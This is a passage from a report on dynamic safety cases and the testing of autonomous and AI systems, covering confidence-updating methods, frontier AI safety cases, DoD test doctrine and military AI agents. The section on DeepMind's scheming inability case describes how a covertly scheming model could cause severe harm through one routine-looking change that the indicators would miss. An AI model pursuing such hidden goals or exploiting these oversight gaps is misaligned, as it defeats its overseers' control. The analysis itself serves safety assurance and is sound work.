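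However, the example's counts are slightly inconsistent. Denney and Pai treat the safeguard as needed in all ten operations, but count hidden markings only in the four where it failed. If the markings were hidden ten times, the estimated frequency of hidden markings should rise further. If they were hidden only four times, the safeguard failed every time it was needed. By a rough calculation, the risk after the first change would be 2.1 times the baseline in the first case and 1.7 times in the second, rather than 1.5. The figures are only illustrative, but real operators could easily make the same mistake if they recorded a safeguard's failures but not every occasion when it was needed.

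Old evidence can also outweigh new evidence. With 3,200 flight tests and the same 75% success rate, four failures in ten operations would lower the estimate only to 74.95%. That is correct if nothing has changed since the tests, but a sudden run of failures is often a sign that something has. Denney and Pai's prototype also passes only averages through the model, so a safeguard tested 32 times and one tested 3,200 times would give the same accident figure. They plan to pass the uncertainty through as well.

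In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, NASA researchers Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues (2024) get the data by connecting the safety argument to the software that operators already use to monitor and control remote vehicles. This avoids building a second monitoring system.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, want an update that reacts immediately when an indicator is breached. They use subjective logic, which splits an opinion about a claim into belief that it is true (*b*), disbelief (*d*) and uncertainty (*u*). The three always sum to one. For *r* supporting observations and *s* contrary ones, the method adds a constant *W*, usually 2, to get a total *T* = *r* + *s* + *W*. Each part of the opinion is a share of that total:

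*b* = *r* / *T*

*d* = *s* / *T*

*u* = *W* / *T*

Uncertainty is 1 before any observations and falls as evidence arrives, more slowly when *W* is larger. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, which with the usual settings starts as the uniform prior used for the hospital and headquarters agents.

Their example is a vision system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The uncertainty depends only on the number of cones in the test, so Herd and Heinemann increase it by hand to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data. The size of the increase is a judgement, like the quarter weight on the headquarters agent's old runs.

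In operation, software examines ten video frames at a time. A frame violates the indicator if the system misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The ten results form an opinion about the indicator, which the software uses to update the claim in two steps. It first adds the new observations to the old ones, as in Bayesian updating. It then applies a penalty that moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

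The table gives an invented example that starts from six supporting observations. It assumes the simplest penalty that fits this description, in which a disbelief of 0.25 in the indicator removes a quarter of the belief in the claim.

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any driving | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 frames, no violations | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50 frames, no violations | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 |
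| 10 frames, 3 violations, before the penalty | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 10 frames, 3 violations, after the penalty | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Herd and Heinemann ran three scenarios in a driving simulator. In a drive with repeated violations, an opinion that began with high belief and high uncertainty ended with less of both, as disbelief grew. In a drive without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short drive at night left some uncertainty because it produced too little evidence, so the owner would need to collect more data before deciding anything.

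The penalty matters most for a claim with a long record. If the cone detector, with its 2,440 test results, had three violations in ten frames, adding the counts alone would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955, while applying the penalty would lower it to 0.72.

But after such a penalty, belief no longer measures how often the system works. Suppose exactly one frame in ten violates the indicator in every window. Adding the counts would raise belief from the 0.75 in the table to 0.89 after ten windows, close to the true share of good frames. With the penalty, belief falls to 0.56 and keeps falling, although the system has not got worse. Herd and Heinemann chose responsiveness over agreement with Bayes' rule, which is reasonable for an alarm. A register should base its estimate on the plain counts and use the penalised figure only to trigger a review.

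Monitoring was also easier in the simulator than it would be on a road. The software could count missed cones because the simulator held the position of every cone. On a road, the operator would need a second sensor, people to label recordings, or some indirect sign of error to detect misses. The method also assumes that windows are independent, but a cone hidden behind a lorry may stay hidden for many frames. Salako and Zhao's results on correlated tests suggest that this could make the calculated uncertainty much too small.

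Some researchers doubt that confidence in an argument should be a precise number. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, finds numerical methods subjective and hard to interpret, and proposes a language in which an assessor can write "very high belief" and make that rating depend on an indicator's current value. Diemert's phrases are better defined than the Nimrod team's "improbable" because each stands for a mathematical range. A register would still need the counts behind them.

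### Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a December 2024 paper by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, proposed a system for keeping safety cases up to date for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes it as semi-automated. It combines safety performance indicators with "checkable" arguments, in which software can test whether a claim still matches the current state of the system.

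Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the system on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. The template splits this claim into smaller ones and supports them with the results of capability tests. The example uses invented figures to illustrate how such a system could work.

| Step | Example | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Each new version attempts 40 hacking tasks, and the argument allows it to complete at most 5 | Software |
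| Trigger a revision | A new version completes 9 | Software |
| Check the argument | The claim about hacking ability loses its support, and so does every claim that depends on it | Software |
| Decide | Delay the release, add safeguards, or argue that the tasks are too easy to indicate danger | People |

A change to the system could also trigger a revision of the safety case without any new test result. For example, if the developer gives the model internet access, results obtained without it no longer support the claim.

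The last option in the table is the weak point, because a developer who can revise the argument whenever a test fails can also raise the limit from 5 to 10. Sometimes a higher limit will be right, because the tasks may have been too easy. But the person who approves it should not be the one who wants to release the model, and the old limit should stay on record, as in a British hazard log.

*A Structured Approach* offers its own pattern for releasing an updated model. The developer shows that the update followed a controlled procedure, that the indicators stayed within limits set in advance, and that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one. The last requirement is easier to meet when the developer runs too few trials. If the old version failed once and the new one five times in 200 trials each, the difference would not be statistically significant, so a version that may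 be five times as dangerous would pass. Another pattern in the same paper is safer because the developer must show that any increase in risk is smaller than a stated margin, which is harder to do with too few trials.

### Too much evidence and no shared standards

Dynamic safety cases are still rare in the literature on AI. *A Structured Approach* examined 112 studies of safety cases and structured arguments and found that at most 10% linked claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions about what to do. It attributes this to the volume of evidence from live systems, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and the lack of common standards and tools.

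Herd and Heinemann reduce the volume of evidence by condensing each window of frames into one opinion. They suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set period, so that a brief glitch doesn't stop a whole fleet. Under their scheme, safety managers would watch the live figures, and regulators would receive periodic summaries and a record of how the operator handled each violation.

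Another remedy is to divide the argument into modules, so that a change affects only some of them. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines modular and dynamic safety cases for systems that reconfigure themselves while running. Modules save work but can hide interactions between them. For example, if Waymo's engineers had rechecked only the prediction software they had changed, they could have missed the school-bus fault.

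In safe.trAIn, a rail project that Diemert describes, software automatically adds new test results to the safety case, and indicators confirm or undermine claims about the AI model. An independent authority then assesses each version, concentrating on the latest changes. This keeps the workload manageable, but a reviewer who looks mainly at changes may never revisit an old assumption.

Standards are harder for one company to supply alone. Two developers can both claim "robustness" but mean different things by it and support it with different tests. *A Structured Approach* proposes shared templates, a tool for checking completeness and a public-sector registry of approved cases. These would make cases easier to compare, but a regulator would still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

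### The York critique

Habli, who helped propose dynamic safety cases in 2015, is also one of the York researchers who criticise safety cases for frontier AI. In their March 2026 paper, Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it, but they do not object to updating safety cases.

They object mainly that these cases begin too late. Developers train a model, test it for dangerous behaviour and then argue that it is safe to deploy because the tests found nothing serious. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and the tests before release are only part of the argument for its safety. An equivalent case for a model would cover decisions such as which information about biological weapons to leave out of the training data.

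Feakins and colleagues also question how AI researchers choose hazards. One influential framework covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. A model trained towards the wrong goal might do limited harm in one setting and enormous harm in another, and it is unclear at what point a safety case based on this framework would include the fault. With a hazard log, developers would list the fault from the start and revise its severity later.

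In partial reply, *A Structured Approach* argues that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so they cannot specify its behaviour in advance as an engine's designers can. The safety argument therefore has to rely more on testing the finished model. Feakins and colleagues accept that many numerical methods from safety engineering may not transfer to AI, but this doesn't excuse leaving training decisions out of the safety case.

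The worked example covers two hazards: a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. For each, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The structure is an improvement, but the evidence comes from published research on various methods. That research shows that suitable controls exist but doesn't measure how well they work together on a particular model. Anyone releasing that model would still need the failure rates and upper bounds that a register should contain.

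Dynamic updating answers only part of the York critique. It extends the safety argument beyond release, but it cannot supply the missing reasoning about how the developer trained the model.

### Whether updating can repair a missing claim

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argues that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers do not share. The argument is that to cause such harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini lacks at least one.

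*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review in which six people examined this case for about one day a week over three months. The reviewers praised its clear structure but found little evidence that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Both accidents resulted from access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary controls, without any deception.

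The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike losses are above it. DeepMind could also answer that its case concerns scheming, not accidents. The examples still weaken the argument, because a scheming model with the same access could do similar damage through one change that looks routine.

If DeepMind made this case dynamic, it would presumably attach indicators to the model's scores for stealth and situational awareness. A higher score would weaken a claim already in the argument, and software could flag it within minutes. But both scores could stay low while the company gave the model access to increasingly important systems. The argument needs a further claim, that ordinary controls would stop a single harmful change. Until someone adds that claim, it has no indicator, so no data can lower confidence in it.

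Software can find some gaps in a safety argument. Denney and Pai define a consistency check that requires every measurable claim to have an indicator and every indicator to have a place in the argument. The check finds unmeasured claims, but it misses hazards that no claim addresses. It also doesn't cover changes to the safety architecture, such as replacing a safeguard.

Counting all accidents, whatever their cause, can show that the list of causes is incomplete. The model predicts that the approved taxiing aircraft will leave the runway 1.6 times in 100,000 operations. If the model is right, the chance of two or more such accidents in the first 10,000 operations is only about 1%. Two accidents that early would give the operator good reason to suspect an unlisted cause, but only after both had happened. Automatic updating could make matters worse by attributing both accidents to the two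 listed causes, which would lower the estimated reliability of safeguards that had worked. AI developers cannot wait for two of the catastrophes they worry about before learning that a cause is missing.

Monitors that detect unfamiliar conditions give earlier warning. Herd and Heinemann mention a framework that includes monitors for "unknown unknowns", situations the argument does not cover. An alert from such a monitor can prompt engineers to investigate, but they still have to work out what the danger is and what claim would address it.

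Language models may be able to do more of this work. Researchers already use them to write defeaters, which are objections that would undermine a claim if true. A defeater can point to a hazard that the argument leaves out, so generating defeaters is the most promising way to automate the search for missing claims. The results are hard to judge, however. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports that two safety experts in a 2024 study agreed little on the quality of machine-written defeaters. It proposes rating them with a program instead, but a program trained on disputed ratings will produce ratings open to the same dispute. Current models are much better than those of 2024, and a useful test would be to give them the DeepMind case and count how many of the human reviewers' objections they find.

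For now, people have to look for missing claims. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single round, without any back-and-forth with the company. No developer will repeat that for every update, so the safety case should state which events require a new search. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends recording how the system can change during the period that a safety claim covers. If the record allows new training data but not new permissions, giving the model access to another company system invalidates the claim, even if every indicator is still within its limits.

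## US defence doctrine for testing autonomous systems

Armed forces also have to decide which changes to a system require new evidence, and they may change the software, the mission and the terrain within a few weeks. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) advises American test teams on gathering evidence from the first draft of the requirements until the system is in service.

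Engineers use developmental testing to find faults while they can still fix them. Operational testing usually comes later and shows whether ordinary troops can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. The guidebook deals mainly with developmental testing of machines that act physically, such as driverless trucks and undersea vehicles, whether their behaviour comes from training or from complex rules. It excludes decision aids that do not act physically, so it does not cover language-model agents that advise commanders.

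A driver prevents many accidents that a truck's designers did not foresee. The department points out that when nobody is driving, more responsibility for safety passes to the designers, developers and testers.

### From cheap simulation to a few realistic tests

Nobody can test a driverless truck in every combination of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action, so the department recommends starting with one component, such as an object detector and its camera, and testing it in a very large number of cheap simulations. The results show where the component nearly always succeeds, where it nearly always fails, and where the outcome is uncertain. Testers then run their few expensive, realistic tests under the uncertain conditions. As in QinetiQ's process for Dstl, each round of testing focuses on what was still uncertain after the previous one.

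Information theory supports this choice. If a test passes with probability *p*, its result carries at most −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information. This limit is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and 0.08 bits when *p* is 99%. Unlike the value of information, this measure does not account for harm, so a condition with a rare but deadly failure may still deserve more tests.

In an invented example, a truck's obstacle detector works well by day in simulation, fails in thick dust, and misses 5% of obstacles at dusk. Testers take the real camera to a track at dusk and set out 20 obstacles. If the results match the simulation, they add either another component, such as the steering software, or a new kind of terrain, and begin again. If the results differ, the department advises looking for a flaw in the simulation first. Testers repair it and rerun the batch before widening the scope.

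Twenty obstacles are too few to check the simulation properly. If testers treat four or more misses as a disagreement, they will raise a false alarm less than 2% of the time. But if the real miss rate is 15% instead of the simulated 5%, they will detect the difference only 35% of the time. With 100 obstacles and the alarm set at ten misses, they would detect it 94% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Realistic tests are expensive, so testers can run only a few, and a match with the simulation is often weaker evidence than it seems.

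The cycle can also miss failures whose causes the simulator doesn't model. If low sun dazzles the real camera and the simulator doesn't model glare, the simulator will class bright days as easy, and testers will have little reason to run trials in them. The department recommends adversarial tests, which search systematically for failures, but a search in the same simulator will also miss failures caused by glare. Testers should probably reserve some realistic trials for conditions picked at random from those the simulator classes as easy.

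Department regulations require testers to use statistical methods, including designed experiments, in which they change several conditions at once according to a plan. Seven yes-or-no conditions have 128 combinations, but a plan of eight runs can estimate the separate effect of each condition if the conditions don't interact. Conditions often do interact in tests of autonomous systems, so testers need more than eight runs. For example, a camera may work in dust and at dusk but fail when it is dusty at dusk.

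When a system fails a realistic test, the result alone doesn't show why. The US Department of Defense recommends recording the system's internal states, which it calls cognitive instrumentation, so that testers can see, for example, whether an autonomous truck failed to detect an obstacle or detected it but responded wrongly. The department admits that resources for this are lacking.

### Combining the evidence and adding a monitor

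After several cycles, the test team has results from simulations, track trials and military exercises, and perhaps some mathematical proofs. The department wants the team to combine them into one assurance argument for the official or organisation that certifies the system. The argument for the truck might use simulation to estimate the failure rate across thousands of conditions, and track trials to show that the simulation is accurate. If the track trials contradict the simulation at dusk, the team has to withdraw every claim about dusk that relies on the simulation.

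The argument is easier to make if the truck carries a runtime monitor. This is a separate program that watches the agent during operation and can override it, for instance by stopping the truck. The department allows weaker evidence about the agent if a validated monitor is on board, because two things then have to go wrong before anyone is hurt:

P(harm) = P(unsafe action) × P(monitor misses it, given an unsafe action)

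Suppose the army will accept one collision with a person in 100,000 trips. Testers can estimate how many collision-free trips they need by dividing 3 by the acceptable failure rate, which gives about 300,000 without a monitor. If a monitor misses at most 1% of unsafe actions, the agent can act unsafely once in 1,000 trips and still meet the target. To support both limits, testers need about 3,000 trips in which the agent never acts unsafely, plus about 300 unsafe actions, all of which the monitor catches. Each limit then holds with 95% confidence, and both together with at least 90%.

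This saving depends on testing the monitor against the unsafe actions that the truck actually commits. Suppose a tenth of them happen in dust that blinds a camera shared by the agent and the monitor. The monitor then misses all of those and 1% of the rest, or 10.9% in total, and the collision rate is 11 times the limit. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to multiplying the failure rates of several versions of a program. Giving the monitor its own sensor, preferably of a different kind, would reduce the problem.

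Monitors are particularly useful for learned agents because the same monitor can guard any agent that connects to it in the same way. Retraining the truck leaves the monitor unchanged, so evidence about the monitor stays valid longer than evidence about the agent. The monitor still needs checking after retraining, because the truck may make new kinds of mistakes.

The department lists several difficulties with monitoring a system in real time. The boundary between safe and unsafe has many dimensions, and the monitor has to check it as the system runs. The monitor also takes computing power from the rest of the system and needs its own verification. There may be no safe action to fall back on. Stopping a truck on a road under fire may be worse than driving on, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. A register entry for the monitor should therefore include its unnecessary interventions as well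 as its failures to intervene.

### Certification task by task

Testers have traditionally passed or failed a system on each requirement. The US Department of Defense recommends instead judging whether the system can perform particular tasks that its mission requires, and certifying it for those tasks first. It compares this to human training, where people gain qualifications one at a time.

| Task | Trips | Unsafe actions | Decision |
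|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a crewed truck by day | 3,000 | 0 | Certified |
| Drive alone inside a base | 400 | 1 | Certified with a remote supervisor and a low speed limit |
| Drive alone through a town | 50 | 3 | Withheld |

Over all 3,450 trips, the truck acted unsafely on 0.12%, with an upper bound of about 0.27%. It would pass a single limit of 0.5% and be cleared for every task, including driving in the town, where it acted unsafely on 6% of trips. Certification by task lets the army use the truck in convoys while engineers work on its driving in towns.

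In practice, one task can turn into another. A truck that loses sight of its convoy is now driving alone, perhaps in a town, and needs a tested rule for what to do next. The department warns that even tests of the integrated system may not reveal every behaviour that emerges in the field.

The comparison with human training also has limits. A driver who learns to handle towns usually still knows how to follow a convoy, but retraining can damage a learned agent's older skills, so its earlier certificates should expire. The department also suggests basing pass marks on the standards that human operators must meet. This gives testers a familiar baseline, but those standards leave out mistakes that people hardly ever make, such as a driver taking a shadow for a wall.

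The department concedes that writing realistic scenarios takes time and money, and that judging complicated decisions is partly subjective. Someone who wants the truck in service can also define a task narrowly enough for it to pass.

### Growth curves and what they leave out

A system under development should fail less often as engineers fix its faults. The department recommends counting major failures, minor failures, losses of control and wrong decisions, then using statistical curves to estimate the trend and predict when the system will be good enough. A common curve for reliability growth is

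*N*(*t*) = λ*t*^β

where *N*(*t*) is the expected number of failures by hour *t*. The scale λ is the expected number by the end of the first hour. If β is below 1, failures become rarer over time. If it is 1, the rate is constant, and above 1 the system is getting worse. The failure rate at any moment is the slope of the curve, λβ*t*^(β − 1). With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the expected number of failures is √*t* and the rate is 0.5/√*t*.

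| Test hours | Expected failures so far | Failures per hour | Hours per failure at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.025 | 40 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 250,000 | 500 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The first ten failures take 100 hours and the next ten take 300, and the failure rate halves between hour 100 and hour 400. Each further halving requires four times as many total hours. A manager who needs no more than one failure per 100 hours can plan for another 2,100 hours of testing after hour 400. Reaching one failure per 1,000 hours would mean running a single truck day and night for more than 28 years, so a manager who needs that rate should change the design instead.

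Such predictions can easily be wrong. The department warns against choosing an unsuitable curve, estimating its parameters badly or ignoring its assumptions, and notes that a simple model may not fit a complex system. With ten failures, as in the example, the estimate of β has a typical error of about 0.16. If β were really 0.6, and the truck had still failed ten times by hour 100, it would take about 8,800 hours to reach one failure per 100 hours, instead of 2,500.

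Most of these models do not account for changes in the environment, which is their most serious limitation. Suppose the truck moves from desert to forest at hour 400, and failures there are four times as frequent. The curve predicts 2.4 failures in the next 100 hours, but the truck will have about 9.4. If the truck moves to easier ground instead, it will fail less often than predicted, and a manager may credit the engineers with an improvement that came from the terrain.

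Growth curves are awkward to combine with the department's test cycle because testers keep widening the scope and seeking out conditions where the system's performance is in doubt. Failures may therefore rise only because the tests have become harder. One remedy is to repeat a fixed set of conditions in every cycle and draw the curve from those results alone. Zheng and colleagues could fit a growth curve to driverless cars more easily because the cars' failures occurred on public roads rather than in tests chosen for their difficulty.

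Growth curves also fit retrained agents poorly. The curves are smooth, which suits a long series of small repairs, but retraining can suddenly introduce a serious new fault. Growth curves are therefore better for planning a test programme than for deciding whether to field a particular version.

### The binding rules and who decides

The guidebook is advisory, but other rules are binding, including Instruction 5000.89, which requires the armed services to carry out developmental, operational and live-fire testing. Live-fire tests examine how well a system survives attack and how lethal its weapons are. Developmental testers must start while the requirements are still being written, so that they can check whether the requirements are measurable. The department acknowledges that testers have often had little part in that stage. A separate manual covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems.

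Weapons have stricter rules, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons must pass two reviews.

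| Decision | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Start formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Field the weapon | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |

The directive's test rules require rigorous and realistic testing but set no maximum failure rate. These gates therefore depend on the judgement of senior officials, who can refuse a weapon that has passed all its tests or approve one with a worrying record. Unlike the people who signed off the Nimrod, these officials do not manage the weapon's development, so they are under less pressure to finish it.

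Some of the rules for later changes resemble review triggers in a risk register. After the first operational tests, the service must check that any further change has not degraded critical safety features. If a change creates a new operating state, such as a mode for flying without radio contact, testers must examine how the weapon behaves in it. Changes to how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. The service must also monitor whether the design or the environment has changed enough to need more testing.

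The director of operational test and evaluation, who heads an independent office in the Pentagon, decides how much new testing these changes require. How well the rules work therefore depends on whether that office can notice and understand each change.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says the update was due within 90 days, by early September. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid update could speed up fielding, compress testing and reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

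According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished draft legislation in June that would write the existing review into law, making the rules harder to change, and specify criteria for testing. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Each service could use this record to learn about faults that another had already found, which it could not do if each weapon had a separate register.

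### Vague requirements and the price of realism

Testers can't judge a result if nobody has said what the system should do. The department says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable.

Directive 3000.09's best-known requirement is hard to test. It obliges designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security explains that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that the US said in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but a tester needs something measurable, for example that an operator can abort an attack within five seconds in 99% of attempts. The Senate draft partly meets this need by listing features such as a means to intervene and records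 of how the weapon selected its targets.

The definition of a target can be just as unclear. A Just Security article describes a commander sending a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may pursue them individually. Until someone settles that, a test team running the same scenario cannot say whether a hit on a lone tank is a success or an unintended attack.

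Whether a weapon is autonomous can also depend on the orders for its use. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to attack. A commander who dropped that step would make the weapon more autonomous without changing any software. Such a change of orders should trigger a review of the weapon's risk register.

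Realistic tests are expensive because they need vehicles, ranges, trained people and a convincing enemy. The department argues that its cycle saves money overall by removing redundant whole-system tests. It also suggests a shared digital test range, so that a family of vehicles can use the same simulators and monitors. Both ideas are sensible, but a programme has to pay for its simulators before it saves anything, and a manager with a deadline may prefer to skip the early cycles.

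### The cut to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut more than half its staff. The office had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, and the order left 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, counts authorised civilian posts, so its starting figure is slightly higher.

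| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

By January 2026, the office had regained about a quarter of the lost posts, mostly in space and cyber. The number of weapons programmes it oversaw also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office had about three programmes for each civilian post before the cut, nearly six just after it, and still almost four in January 2026 if the list had not changed. The shorter list reduced the office's workload, but 92 fewer programmes had an independent check on their testing.

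Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports an expected saving of $300 million a year.

Critics answered that the office existed because the services had not tested their own weapons adequately. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) made this argument and predicted that the cut would lead to deaths and waste money. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that Warren and another Democrat, Donald Norcross, wrote in October 2025 that there was no evidence the department had assessed the effects. POGO, a group that monitors government spending, adds in its fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops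 at Risk* that the order ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise.

Former officials gave more mixed assessments. Those in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. That is possible because the services still run the tests and the office oversees them. Former senior officials in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought weapons might reach troops faster, but with less independent oversight.

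GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also feared that the services might avoid some required tests by using a faster route for buying weapons. These are the views of people whose office had just lost most of its civilian posts, but the workload figures support them. Nobody has yet shown that the reorganisation made a particular weapon worse, though undocumented shortcomings are hard to count.

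The reorganisation also interrupted access to test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, where Tate wrote the briefing on assurance cases, manages the office's test data under contract. When work on a support contract stopped, staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. A similar interruption could prevent reviewers from opening the test results linked in a risk register. GAO asks whether the department needs its own repository.

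The office may face more cuts. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request in 2026 would reduce its funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft from the same year would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt.

For learned agents, the loss of expertise may matter more than the number of posts. Testers can automate many of the checks after a software update, but somebody still has to recognise that the update has created a new operating state. An officer who knows ships but has just taken over a driverless truck may fail to recognise this.

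### The British approach

Britain faces similar pressures and uses stronger language than the US. In a test strategy updated on 30 January 2026, the MOD writes that testing "increasingly doesn't need to be a segregated gateway activity" and describes a shift from testing performance to coaching it. It expects to update some systems within minutes or hours, which leaves no time for a long separate test.

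The ministry also thinks it can no longer rely on live tests alone. Trials of many connected systems would be too expensive, satellites can watch the ranges, and British ranges cannot easily reproduce the electronic interference of a real battlefield. The ministry plans to combine simulation and range trials with data from exercises and operations. Much of this resembles the American cycle, but the ministry puts more emphasis on learning from systems already in use.

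Testing that helps developers throughout development can improve a system faster than a single test at the end, but testers who have spent months helping a developer may find it harder to say that the system is not ready. The US directive at least specifies which officials must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters service. If Britain relies less on testing to decide whether a system can enter service, it needs to keep a separate person who can refuse approval.

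Britain's policy on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. British testers will find it as hard as American testers do to set a pass mark for "appropriate" oversight.

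## AI agents in military command: when tests describe a different system

On 25 June 2026, the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched Agent Network, a network of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, including possible targets, within seconds. In the launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The officials also promise "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but do not say who will test the agents or what result would keep them out of use. The US guidebook on testing autonomous systems does not cover agents of this kind.

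No test results for Agent Network appear to be public. The department's digital and AI office, CDAO, plans to build a common framework first and deploy the first targeting agents within a year. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes the aim as embedding agents in command systems such as Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines data for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September.

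The number of agents is also growing elsewhere in the department. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that staff had deployed more than 60,000 of them through its general AI platform. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) describes no tests of these agents. A security official outside the Agent Network programme said that governing all the department's agents would be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

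Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 leaves little time for testing. It calls for the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that this will be a primary criterion for buying models. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the strategy as accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If testers checked 100 of an agent's recommendations every day for 30 days and found no serious error, they could be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors was below about 0.1%. But a newer model might be due by then, and most of that evidence would be about the old one.

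### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Two months after the launch, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how much confidence current test methods can justify in agents like these. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO defence bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test behind each practice, keeping only those that the description stated or directly implied. They found eight assumptions and think that agents weaken all of them.

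| Assumption | What testers take for granted | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | The agent puts together new actions as it works |
| Known inputs | They can list the system's inputs in advance | The agent decides which sources to consult |
| Fixed connections | The tools and databases the system uses stay the same after deployment | Operators can add tools and further agents later |
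| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small variations build up |
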